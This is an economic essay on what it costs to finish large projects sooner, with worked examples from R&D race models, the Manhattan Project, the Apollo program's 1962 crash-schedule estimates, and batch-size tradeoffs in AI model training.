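By the same arithmetic, a rival can also slow a firm down. If a firm is sure that a stronger competitor will finish in 18 months, it can't profitably finish first, so it goes back to the five-year schedule. If the winner would also take most of its new customers, leaving it $1 million a year, its best schedule would lengthen to ten years. The project would then pay only if the benefits lasted beyond year 20, so the firm might well drop it.

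Kamien and Schwartz (1974), in *Risky R & D with Rivalry*, studied a firm that doesn't know when a competitor might appear. The threat lowers the expected return on every plan, so the firm may turn down a project it would have pursued alone. But once the firm has started a project, the threat never makes it quit before someone succeeds.

Quick imitation can also remove the reason to hurry. If competitors copy the product three years after launch and wipe out its profits, the firm in the worked case earns $12 million in total no matter when it launches. If we ignore interest, the firm gains nothing by finishing sooner, and it loses money on any schedule shorter than 8.3 years.

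Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, found that more rivals make each firm work harder if a patent gives the winner the whole reward, but may make each firm ease off if imitators profit too. Even when copying is as profitable as inventing, firms in the model don't simply wait to copy, because all their rivals might fail.

Patents may matter less than this suggests. In Scherer's 2014 simulations, innovation was profitable without them in most cases because of the other advantages of being first. The exceptions were mainly small markets where rivals copied the innovation and took customers quickly.

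*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) presents a model in which each firm spends less, and so moves more slowly, as the number of rivals grows, but the industry's first innovation still arrives earlier because more firms are trying.

Data on firms don't settle which effect is stronger. Many studies have found that industries with moderate competition do the most research, but the pattern tends to disappear once researchers adjust for how much opportunity each industry's technology offers. Scott and Scott (2014), in *Innovation Rivalry*, tried to avoid this problem by looking at one kind of research, manufacturers' efforts to reduce certain toxic emissions, across many industries. They found the reverse pattern, with the most research in markets with either many sellers or very few. With a more flexible version of their analysis, they found both patterns in the same data, over different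 ranges of competition.

*Racing to Invest?* found that drug firms' research spending was only weakly correlated after controlling for events that affected them all. This counts against firms matching each other dollar for dollar, though the study did not rule out subtler rivalry. These studies also measure how much firms spend, and a firm can spend more without finishing sooner.

### Do firms hurry too much or too little?

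When one firm takes sales from another, its gain is the other's loss, so the transfer by itself doesn't benefit society. Baker (2007) notes that in theoretical models there can be too much innovation when innovators profit mainly by taking business from rivals. In the worked case, $5 million of the $9 million each firm gains from saving a year comes from taking its rival's sales, which is a reason to think firms hurry too much.

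On the other hand, users usually get more from a product than they pay for it. The firm ignores this extra benefit when it chooses a date, which is a reason to think it hurries too little. In the simple diagram in Scherer's 2014 paper, demand falls in a straight line as price rises and a single seller charges the most profitable price, so the users' extra benefit is exactly half of the seller's profit.

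For the firms in the worked case, half of $4 million is $2 million a year. The best duration for society is then √(100/6), or about 4.1 years. A firm alone would take 5 years, which is too slow, and a firm in the race would take 3.3, which is too fast. With a larger uncharged benefit, the race can be just right or still too slow:

| Users' uncharged benefit per product ($ million a year) | Best duration for society (years) | Firm alone (years) | Firm in the race (years) |
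|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Which argument holds depends on whether the sales taken from rivals exceed the benefit that users get for free, and both are hard to measure.

The table assumes that society wants both products. If either one would serve every customer, the second project could be a waste of $30 million, although it would insure against the first one failing. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accepts that uncertainty justifies some duplication, but shows that competition can produce too much of it. The industry as a whole may do too much research even if each firm does less than society would like, because too many firms have entered.

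A lack of rivals can slow development. The chapter *Competition and Innovation* recounts the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 point that a secure monopolist with a new invention partly replaces its own sales. If the monopolist's old product earns $3 million of the $4 million a year, the new one adds only $1 million, and the best duration for the firm is ten years, compared with five for a newcomer with no existing sales to lose.

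Scherer (2007), in *Markets and Uncertainty in Pharmaceutical Development*, suggested that the two errors might roughly cancel out in the drug industry. If firms keep adding research paths until competition for monopoly positions uses up nearly all the profit, the total may come close to what is best for society. But he found little evidence on whether this happens.

Racing can also slow research by making firms secretive. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can disclose or hide the useful discoveries they make on the way to a final product. When the reward for winning is very large, firms may hide discoveries that would have helped everyone, which can delay the final product.

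Weapons programs have no sales from which to estimate the value of finishing a month sooner, so Peck and Scherer weighted a weapon's usefulness in combat by the chance that combat would occur. In peacetime, this method spreads the benefit fairly evenly over the years. During a war, finishing a month sooner can be worth far more, but only if the weapon is ready before the fighting ends.

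## What did haste cost in the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, tested one in July 1945, a month before Japan surrendered. By the end of that year it had spent about $1.9 billion, roughly half of it on plants that a program with only one route to the bomb would not have built. Nobody ever worked out what a slower program would have cost, so this half may not be the cost of haste.

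### Several ways to make bomb material

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them, releasing enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going. Physicists knew of two candidates. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg discovered in 1941, forms inside a nuclear reactor.

Uranium-235 is chemically the same as the rest of the uranium, so engineers separate it by a tiny difference in mass. In gaseous diffusion, they pump a uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to the rest of the uranium by about 0.43 percent, so enriching natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 takes more than 1,600 passes. In electromagnetic separation, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply. A centrifuge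 spins the gas so that the heavier molecules collect at the outside. In thermal diffusion, a liquid uranium compound sits between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter molecules drift toward the hot wall and rise.

Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium much more easily than uranium's isotopes can be separated from each other. But in early 1942 nobody had yet run a reactor or made a visible amount of plutonium.

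### Conant's choice

In May 1942 James Conant, a chemist who advised the government on war research, had to recommend which methods of producing fissile material to develop. Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* lists four: gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, the centrifuge and plutonium. Conant himself wrote of five, probably because he counted graphite and heavy-water plutonium reactors separately. He could back them all, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, or choose one and risk ending up with no bomb.

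*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes Conant's reasons for not dropping any of the five methods. They looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays might make some six months or a year slower than others, so dropping any could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Conant thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead and that a delay of three months might be fatal. He added that there was much less need to hurry or to bet so heavily if the military expected a dozen or two bombs only to supplement its other weapons.

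He also had the less lofty worry that physicists whose method was not chosen might complain publicly. That June, President Roosevelt approved work on all the routes, asking only whether the money was available.

At the May meeting, the program chiefs predicted six bombs by July 1944. The first test took place a year later than that, and the project cost several times the hundreds of millions of dollars Conant had in mind. Since the estimates for the fast program were so inaccurate, an estimate for a slow one would have meant little.

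### From the laboratory to the factory

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took command in September 1942. In October he asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for a bomb. He expected a margin of error of 25 or 50 percent, but they told him the estimate was correct within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

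By November 1942 the project's leaders had decided to skip the pilot phase, in which engineers test a process in a small plant before building a large one. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they froze the designs of the production plants before research on three unproven processes was finished, knowing that later findings would force changes. The trial runs brought repeated shutdowns and extensive troubleshooting.

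K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was the riskiest example. Atomic Archive's *Question Marks* recounts that in mid-1944, when the project was spending $100 million a month, nobody was sure that a suitable barrier could be made for the plant. Without one, K-25, the largest plant in the project, would have been useless.

Plutonium production had a pilot plant, the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, as Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN* notes. But the chemical company DuPont designed and built the full-scale plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, at the same time, so many of the lessons from X-10 came late.

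Skipping pilot plants also made it more expensive to follow several routes. Nelson used the bomb project as an example when he argued for parallel paths in 1959, but his argument depended on cheap prototypes. In May 1942 Conant expected every method to go through a pilot plant, which would have let him drop the weaker ones before paying for factories. Without that stage, the project had to build a full-size plant for each remaining route to find out whether the route worked.

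The project also had to recruit very quickly. Wellerstein (2013) found in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that it grew from almost no employees to 125,310 active employees in 22 months. Keeping workers was harder, since about 20 percent of Hanford's construction workers and 17 percent of Oak Ridge's left each month. At Hanford's rate, keeping 10,000 people at work for a year would require hiring 24,000 replacements. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945.

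Haste was only partly to blame for this turnover. The plants were in remote places for the sake of secrecy, and people also left because of illness, bad living conditions or other jobs.

### How competing routes became stages

In late October 1942 Conant called the centrifuge the "weakest horse", and the project dropped it the next month. Work continued on both gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, with plutonium as a backup for uranium.

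By the spring of 1944 this plan was failing. Neither uranium process had enriched its product enough. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, favored a gun that fired one piece of material into another. But plutonium from the X-10 reactor split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would have set off the reaction too early and fizzled. The gun design could still work with uranium, but the project didn't have enough enriched uranium for it, and it had no workable design for the plutonium it would soon have.

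Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, reorganized the laboratory within two weeks. Most of its staff moved to implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. Implosion had been only a backup, and some scientists doubted that it could work. For a month, Oppenheimer made sure the laboratory could return to the plutonium gun without losing much time, because the new measurements might have been wrong.

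The Navy had been developing thermal diffusion separately from the Manhattan Project. In early 1943 the project's science advisers calculated that a thermal diffusion plant making bomb material on its own would cost about $75 million and produce nothing before 1946. One of them proposed using the method only for the first stages of enrichment, but the committee decided against it. Oppenheimer made much the same proposal in 1944, and Groves agreed. The new plant, S-50, consisted of 21 copies of the Navy's pilot plant.

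By the spring of 1945 the three uranium plants were working in sequence. S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.71 percent to 0.89 percent, K-25 raised it to about 23 percent, and Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, raised it to about 89 percent. Groves explained in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that any one method could have reached the desired purity alone, but a combination worked best.

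Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel paths missed this possibility because they assumed, as in Scherer's model, that a manager starts with a fixed list of rival solutions and eventually picks one. At Oak Ridge, processes that were each falling short succeeded when they were combined. A manager who had eliminated the weaker processes in early 1944 might have closed a plant that was later needed for the Hiroshima bomb.

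The three processes could be combined because they all made the same product, uranium with more uranium-235 in it, so one plant's output could feed the next. Most competing designs can't be combined so easily. The uranium and plutonium routes, for example, could not feed each other, and the project had to carry both through to a finished bomb.

### Where the money went

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, took the project's accounts through December 1945 from the official history and published them in dollars of the time.

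| Item | Cost ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, total | 1,188 | 63% |
| – K-25, gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% |
| – Y-12, electromagnetic separation | 478 | 25% |
| – Headquarters and utilities | 156 | 8% |
| – Clinton Laboratories, including X-10 | 27 | 1% |
| – S-50, thermal diffusion | 16 | 1% |
| Hanford, plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
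| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) points out that about 80 percent of the project's spending went on making the bomb material and only 4 percent on Los Alamos. Nearly three-quarters of the total went on building and equipping sites rather than running them. The project also paid for heavy water in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, but never used it on a large scale during the war.

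A program that followed only one route would have left out about half of this spending, whichever route it chose:

| Only route | Items left out | Spending avoided ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | K-25, Y-12, S-50, heavy water | 1,032 | 55% |
| Electromagnetic separation | K-25, S-50, Hanford, Clinton Laboratories, heavy water | 972 | 51% |
| Gaseous diffusion | Y-12, S-50, Hanford, Clinton Laboratories, heavy water | 937 | 50% |

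These figures are rough. A smaller program would also have needed fewer roads, houses and power lines at Oak Ridge, but Y-12 would probably have had to be larger without enriched material from the other two plants.

### Why half the budget is not the speed premium

The speed premium is the difference between what the project cost and what the cheapest slower version would have cost. A patient sponsor would have tried another route if the first one did poorly, and so might have paid for two or three anyway. The cost of a one-route program is the wrong baseline because that program might have failed.

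The sponsor would also have needed to know where to start, and expert opinion was a poor guide. An early National Academy of Sciences report, published by the National Security Archive, judged the centrifuge and diffusion "definitely adequate" and considered other methods farther from practical use. The project soon abandoned the centrifuge, and electromagnetic separation produced the first bomb-grade uranium in quantity. Gaseous diffusion then proved cheaper, and decades later improved centrifuges replaced it. The best method therefore depended on how soon the government needed the uranium.

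The three uranium plants cost $1,005 million and had value as insurance against the failure of implosion, even though implosion worked. In July 1944 nobody knew how to make a plutonium bomb work, and the uranium gun was the only design in good shape. The plutonium implosion bomb passed its test on July 16, 1945, and the Air Forces dropped another on Nagasaki on August 9, three days after the uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima. With hindsight, plutonium alone would have been enough, and the uranium plants brought the first use of a bomb forward by three days.

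The plants' fate after the war gives a rough upper limit on the waste from duplication. S-50 shut down on September 9, 1945, because it was expensive and could not compete with K-25, according to the National Park Service. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* reports that officials declared Y-12 obsolete soon after the fighting ended and kept only two of its nine separator buildings intact. Together with the heavy water plants, S-50 and Y-12 had cost $520 million, or 28 percent of the total. The actual waste was smaller, because Y-12 and S-50 had already helped make the Hiroshima bomb.

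K-25 and Hanford, which together cost $902 million, stayed useful for much longer. From 1946, K-25 could make highly enriched uranium by itself, and the government added four more diffusion plants at the site, according to Wikipedia's *K-25*. Hanford kept making plutonium, and *Supplying the Nuclear Arsenal*, a history of American production reactors, devotes a chapter to its growth during the arms race. If the government had given up nuclear weapons in 1945, both would have been as useless as Y-12.

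The 28 percent limit covers only duplicated routes. It excludes any waste from redesign, troubleshooting and constant hiring at K-25 and Hanford, which the accounts do not separate from ordinary construction. Haste could therefore have cost more than 28 percent even if every route had been worth building.

### What did a month cost?

S-50 is the clearest example of paying for speed, because Groves added it late solely to get uranium sooner. His advisers thought it would take six months to build, and he allowed less. The first section started up in September 1944, less than three months after he approved the plant, but leaks limited output for months, and the plant became fully operational only in March 1945. The advisers had estimated a cost of $3.5 million. Recorded spending reached $15.7 million by the end of 1945, including operations.

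The official history estimates that S-50 made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb available about a week earlier. Lenfle writes that feeding Y-12 from the other plants very probably saved the uranium route. If so, K-25 was mostly responsible. Groves later wished he had started S-50 sooner and made it bigger.

Paying $15.7 million to save a week is a rate of about $68 million per month saved. The project spent an average of about $49 million a month from September 1942 to August 1945, according to monthly accounts that the historian Stan Norris posted under Wellerstein's article on staffing. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an elasticity of about 1.4, within the usual range of one to two. The match may be a coincidence, since the elasticity rests on one rough estimate for one of the project's many ways of saving time.

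A second calculation gives a wider range. Y-12 and S-50 cost $493 million and made a uranium bomb possible in the summer of 1945, whereas K-25 alone could not have supplied highly enriched uranium until sometime in 1946. They therefore saved between 5 and 17 months, at roughly $30 million to $100 million a month. The saving may have been smaller, because without Y-12 to finish the work, engineers might have made K-25 reach high enrichment sooner.

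Either price was small compared with the cost of the war. Philip Abelson, the physicist who developed thermal diffusion, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *The S-50 Plant* congressional testimony that S-50 had shortened the war by seven days. He put the plant's cost at $25 million and the war's at about $1 billion a day. His figure for the war looks too high for the United States alone, which spent about $300 billion in total, or about $220 million a day. Even so, ending the war a week earlier would have saved about 100 times what S-50 cost, as well as lives.

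But getting uranium a week earlier shortened the war by a week only if Japan's surrender depended on the date of the Hiroshima bombing. The plutonium bomb was ready at almost the same time, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan the week of the bombing.

The original reason for hurrying, fear of a German bomb, turned out to be mistaken. Germany surrendered before the United States had a bomb to test, and Wellerstein notes that the Germans never came close to an industrial program. Conant feared a three-month delay, but it would not have let Germany win. It would have moved the first bomb used against Japan from August to November 1945. Groves was prepared for a much longer war. In early 1945 he proposed adding uranium capacity that would be ready by February 1946, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

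## What would an earlier Moon landing have cost?

In a letter of October 29, NASA (1962) told President Kennedy what it would cost to land astronauts on the Moon six months or a year earlier than planned. The people running a project rarely estimate its cost for several completion dates. Nobody estimated the cost of a slower Manhattan Project, for example. The letter is therefore unusually close to a time-cost curve for a real program.

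Kennedy had set the goal in May 1961. A month earlier, Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official, had told Congress that the agency was aiming for a landing in 1969 or 1970, and that reaching the Moon by 1967 would take much more money. A draft of Kennedy's speech still gave 1967 as the landing date. James Webb, who ran NASA, persuaded the White House to say "within the decade" instead, according to NASA's *The Kennedy Challenge*. NASA then chose late 1967 as its own target, which left about two years for delays.

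### Three dates

Webb called the late 1967 plan a vigorous effort but not a crash program. For a landing in mid-1967, NASA would need another $427 million early in fiscal 1963, which had begun in July 1962. The money would pay for more work on the rockets and for spacecraft hardware that NASA had put off for a year. It would also let Gemini, the two-man program that preceded Apollo, practice a rendezvous in orbit sooner.

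A landing in late 1966 would require a "crash, high-risk effort". NASA would need about $900 million more in fiscal 1963, $800 million more in fiscal 1964, and 10 to 15 percent more over the following three years. Webb listed what the agency would do with it:

- start heavy work on subsystems very early, with no room for a significant failure in tests or flight
- test all the rocket stages in parallel and speed up the first stage of the Advanced Saturn, later called the Saturn V
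- develop alternative components at the same time, in case the first choice failed
- use extensive overtime and multiple shifts
- have contractors hire rapidly, while NASA put heavy effort into rescheduling the work

These cover all three of Peck and Scherer's ways to save time: parallel paths, more people and overlapping stages. The crash plan also left less time to learn from flights, cutting the time between the Advanced Saturn's first flight and its first flight with a crew from 14 months in the existing schedule to nine.

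### The price of each six months

Two weeks later David Bell, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, sent Kennedy a year-by-year comparison in *Memorandum for the President* (1962), which added a slower option. The figures below are in billions of dollars and cover only the lunar program.

| Target date | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1968 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 14.7 |
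| Late 1967 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Mid-1967 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Late 1966 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 16.9 |

With the $1.3 billion budgeted for fiscal 1962, the late 1967 plan came to $16.4 billion.

The two documents give different estimates of the cost of an earlier landing. In Bell's table, the mid-1967 plan costs nothing extra overall, because spending over the next few years falls by the $0.4 billion added in 1963. NASA's officials expected later spending to stay the same, so the $427 million would raise the total cost. For the late 1966 plan, Webb's 10 to 15 percent increase would add $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion to the Bureau's figures for 1965 to 1967, while Bell's table adds only $0.1 billion.

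Either way, the second six months cost far more than the first. The elasticities below assume that the project started in May 1961 and that "late 1967" meant November, so the planned duration was 78 months.

| Time saved | Figures | Extra cost ($ million) | Cost per month saved ($ million) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1967 to mid-1967 | NASA | 427 | 71 | 0.3 |
| Late 1967 to mid-1967 | Budget Bureau | 0 | 0 | 0 |
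| Mid-1967 to late 1966 | NASA | 2,050–2,440 | 340–410 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Mid-1967 to late 1966 | Budget Bureau | 1,800 | 300 | 1.3 |

By NASA's figures, each month in the second step cost about five times as much as each month in the first. The second step's elasticity is within the usual industrial range of one to two. It drops to between 1.2 and 1.4 if we count only the five years and $15.1 billion that remained in November 1962.

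This calculation uses preliminary figures. NASA had based the mid-1967 estimate on detailed studies, but Webb warned that no detailed plan supported the late-1966 estimate, so the steep part of the curve is also the least certain.

The accounts also stop too early, at the end of fiscal 1967 in June 1967, about five months before the planned landing. At that year's rate of spending, five more months would have cost roughly $0.7 billion, more than the $427 million. The first six months might therefore have paid for themselves. The late 1968 plan likewise looks cheapest only because the table leaves out its last year and a half of spending.

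The biggest assumption is that spending the extra money would have achieved the earlier date. Webb put the odds of meeting any target so far ahead at no better than even, and Bell told Kennedy to expect delays of up to a year. If the crash program had gained only three of the second six months, each of those three would have cost twice as much as the table shows.

### Holmes against Webb

Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's manned spaceflight programs, wanted the extra money. On October 9 he had asked Seamans to seek it from Congress, and Seamans had refused, according to *Chariots for Apollo*. Holmes also told Kennedy directly that more money could speed up the landing.

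Kennedy called both sides to the White House on November 21 and taped most of the discussion, which the historian Dwayne Day later transcribed in *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*. Holmes said the money would speed up Apollo, which was short of funds for work it should already have been doing. Webb doubted that it would save much time. He granted that one could run the program through PERT and get a saving of four to six months, but he didn't think big programs worked that way. Seamans agreed that NASA could schedule an earlier landing, but he said problems in a crash program could take longer to sort out than in a better-paced one.

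Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, gave an example of how schedules slip. NASA had planned to put the first American into orbit in 18 to 24 months, but it took 39. An unforeseen structural problem in the rocket caused six or eight months of the delay.

Webb also distrusted the contractors' enthusiasm for speed. Boeing had offered to put 7,000 people on the Saturn's first stage immediately, when NASA's schedule called for 3,900. McDonnell wanted to spend $25 million a month on Gemini, but Webb allowed $16 million. Both companies had spare staff to keep busy, so their offers were weak evidence that the extra people would bring the landing forward. But Webb had his own reasons for doubt, since he would have to defend the rising costs to Congress and wanted to protect NASA's other programs.

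Kennedy cared about the date because he wanted to beat the Soviet Union. He said he was "not that interested in space" and thought finishing second by six months would be very serious. But Bell had already reported no evidence that the Soviets were building a large enough rocket. According to NASA's *Background and Analysis*, Day's account of the dispute, the Soviets had not yet committed to a lunar landing. As with the German bomb, the Americans were racing a rival that was much further behind than they feared.

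NASA explained in a letter of November 30 that the $400 million shortfall was as large as the year's whole budget for major hardware and flights outside the lunar program, together with the university program. Taking the money from this work would mean canceling all of it, which would end the planetary, astronomical, weather and communications missions. The cancellations would also save much less than $400 million, because NASA had already spent a good part of that budget. Webb also opposed asking Congress for a supplement, because he thought the request might endanger the much larger budget for 1964.

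Kennedy neither added the money nor ordered a faster schedule. Holmes continued to argue with Webb and resigned in June 1963.

### How NASA saved time without the crash program

Holmes was right that the schedule was slipping. In September 1963 his successor, George Mueller, calculated that at the program's current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971.

Mueller's remedy was "all-up" testing, in which NASA would fly all the parts of a rocket together from the start instead of testing them over a series of flights, as it had planned. He cut the planned uncrewed Saturn V flights from six to three, and NASA eventually flew only two before putting astronauts on board. He also canceled every crewed flight of the smaller Saturn I.

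All-up testing saved both time and the cost of the canceled flights, so it was more than a move along the existing time-cost curve. But it added risk. If the first stage failed, engineers would learn nothing about the stages above it. Astronauts would also board a rocket that had flown fewer times. All-up testing succeeded, but we can't tell from that how likely it was to fail.

NASA had made a similar gain in 1962 when it chose lunar orbit rendezvous as its way to reach the Moon. In this plan, a single Saturn V would carry a main spacecraft and a small lander, which would separate near the Moon and meet again after the landing. The alternative needed two Saturn V launches per mission, with the payloads meeting in Earth orbit. NASA estimated that the single-launch plan would be at least a year faster and 10 to 15 percent cheaper, according to NASA's *Exploring the Unknown*. The crash program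 promised to save about as much time, but it would have cost about $2 billion extra. However, NASA made its estimate while defending its choice against Kennedy's science adviser, and nobody built the two-launch system for comparison.

Even with fewer test flights, NASA missed its 1967 target by almost two years. Day concludes in NASA's history that the landing had to wait for the lunar module, the small lander, which was not ready to land until the summer of 1969. Its designers faced basic technical problems rather than a shortage of people, so Day thought more money probably would not have helped.

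If so, the crash program would have sped up work that was not on the critical path. Webb's letter listed four milestones that NASA would have to bring forward to land in 1966. All four concerned the rockets or the main spacecraft, not the lunar module, so Kennedy could have paid the whole premium and still had to wait for the lunar module.

Day's judgment is plausible but hard to test, since he doesn't estimate how fast a better-funded team could have built the module. An earlier start might have helped more than a larger budget. NASA needed a separate lander only because it planned to use lunar orbit rendezvous, a method it tentatively chose in July 1962. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, had been presenting the idea to colleagues since 1960.

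### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee in their spacecraft. Pure oxygen filled the cabin, which contained a lot of flammable material, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. NASA had not classified the test as hazardous.

*Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts that critics asked whether the end-of-decade goal had pushed Apollo out of control. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) criticized poor workmanship and inadequate safety procedures but did not name schedule pressure as a cause. It said that overconfidence, after years of successful tests with pure oxygen, had kept people from seeing the danger.

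There was some evidence of such pressure, however. Webb testified that the redesign after the fire included improvements based on knowledge NASA already had but could not have used without a major change to the whole schedule. Workers had also changed the test procedures at the last minute, although investigators found that this had not contributed to the accident.

The committee wanted safety to come first even if that meant missing target dates, but it defended setting such dates. Without a schedule, it argued, the program would need more and more time and money. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy added that NASA must not treat 1969 as a fixed deadline, and that landing later for the sake of safety would not be a disaster.

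The fire delayed the first crewed flight by about 17 or 18 months. NASA's cost estimate for the whole program rose by $472 million, to $23.19 billion, largely because the launch schedule was longer. That is about $27 million for each month of delay, which fits the overhead effect. But the figure includes other effects of the accident, and an unplanned delay probably costs more than a slower schedule chosen in advance.

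### The whole bill

Apollo cost $25.8 billion in dollars of the time, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. The society's Casey Dreier reconstructed the total from NASA budget documents for 1960 to 1973. It is within 1.5 percent of the official estimate given to Congress, according to the society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022). Rockets cost $9.4 billion and spacecraft $8.1 billion, including $2.4 billion for the lunar module.

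Spending rose about tenfold in the first few years and peaked in 1966, three years before the landing. The 1962 plan had put the peak in 1964, and Bell had doubted that costs would fall in 1965 as much as NASA expected.

The Budget Bureau's $16.4 billion included Gemini and the robotic Moon probes. With those added, Dreier's total is $28 billion, but it runs to 1973 and covers all six landings, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, the $11.6 billion gap is at least four times the extra cost that Webb's letter implied for landing a year earlier. Dryden had warned Kennedy that practically every NASA program so far had cost two or three times its first estimate. Because the basic estimate is so uncertain, the cost of landing a month earlier cannot be stated with confidence to the nearest hundred million dollars.

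### Apollo and Artemis

NASA's current Moon program, Artemis, has been slower and cheaper than Apollo. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing. He projects that Artemis will cost about $105 billion from 2017 to a first landing in 2028. Apollo's spending peaked at roughly $42 billion a year, while Artemis has averaged about $6 billion.

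Apollo took about eight years from Kennedy's speech to the landing, and Artemis would take about eleven. If the two programs were points on one time-cost curve, the elasticity would be about 3.2 on a logarithmic basis, well above the usual range.

Apollo and Artemis are not on the same time-cost curve, because Artemis began with much of what Apollo had to create. In the 1960s NASA had to build launch sites and test stands, and its staff grew from about 10,000 to nearly 35,000 in four years. It also spent about $12 billion in 2025 dollars on 21 robotic missions, partly to find out whether a lander would sink into the surface. Artemis can use the old facilities and data, and it can buy from commercial space companies at fixed prices. Its Orion capsule and main rocket were also in development before 2017, so Dreier's total leaves out some of their cost.

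The programs also have different aims, since Artemis is meant to lead to a lasting presence on the Moon. NASA also did not choose the slower pace to minimize cost. Dreier points out that for most of its existence Artemis received about the same amount each year, whatever problems its engineers faced. Some of its $105 billion may therefore have paid to keep staff and contractors in place while work was delayed by a lack of funds. If so, a faster Artemis could have cost less.

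## How much faster can a large AI training run go, and at what cost?

Researchers have directly measured a time-cost curve for one stage of AI development, model training, because a company can train the same small model many times at different speeds and count the computing each run uses. Scherer considered such direct measurement exceptionally difficult for research projects. NASA could run Apollo only once, so the cost of an earlier landing remains an estimate.

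A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes them until the model predicts text well. In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of examples, calculate how to change the parameters to improve the prediction for each example, and apply the average of those changes. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. The examples within a batch don't depend on each other, so they can be divided among many chips and processed at the same time.

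A training run's elapsed time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. A company with more chips can use larger batches, which reduce the number of steps but eventually waste data. It can also split the calculations for each batch more finely, which makes each step quicker but eventually leaves chips waiting for one another.

### What larger batches cost

A small batch gives a noisy estimate of how to change the parameters, because its examples may be unrepresentative. While the batch is small, doubling it removes enough noise that each step achieves almost twice as much and the run needs about half as many steps. Training can therefore go faster with little extra computation. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment that cut the training of an image-recognition model from 29 hours on 8 chips to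 one hour on 256. The batch was 32 times larger and the accuracy was the same, while total chip-hours rose only about 10 percent, from 232 to 256.

Once any two random batches would give nearly the same estimate, making them larger adds cost but little progress. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the whole range with one relation:

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

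Here S is the number of steps a run takes to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples it processes. Smin is the fewest steps possible, which requires very large batches, and Emin is the fewest examples possible, which requires very small ones.

If every step takes the same time and every example costs the same, S measures the run's duration and E its cost. Solving for E gives a time-cost curve:

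E = Emin × (S/Smin) / (S/Smin − 1)

Taking logarithms and differentiating, as with Teece's function, gives

elasticity = 1 / (S/Smin − 1)

A run that takes twice the minimum number of steps uses twice the minimum computing, and the elasticity is 1. Cutting the steps to 1.25 times the minimum raises the computing to five times its minimum and the elasticity to 4, which is as steep as Putnam's equation for software projects.

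McCandlish and colleagues call Emin/Smin the critical batch size. A run with this batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum computation. A run's elasticity is its batch size divided by the critical batch size. The table applies this to a hypothetical run that could never take less than 30 days or cost less than $50 million.

| Batch size (multiple of critical) | Duration (days) | Cost ($ million) | Elasticity | Extra cost per day saved ($ million) |
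|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 150 | 62.5 | 0.25 | – |
| 0.5 | 90 | 75 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 45 | 150 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 250 | 4 | 13.3 |

Each row uses twice as many chips as the one above. The first doubling saves 60 days and the last saves about a week. The usual industrial range of one to two corresponds to batches between one and two times the critical size.

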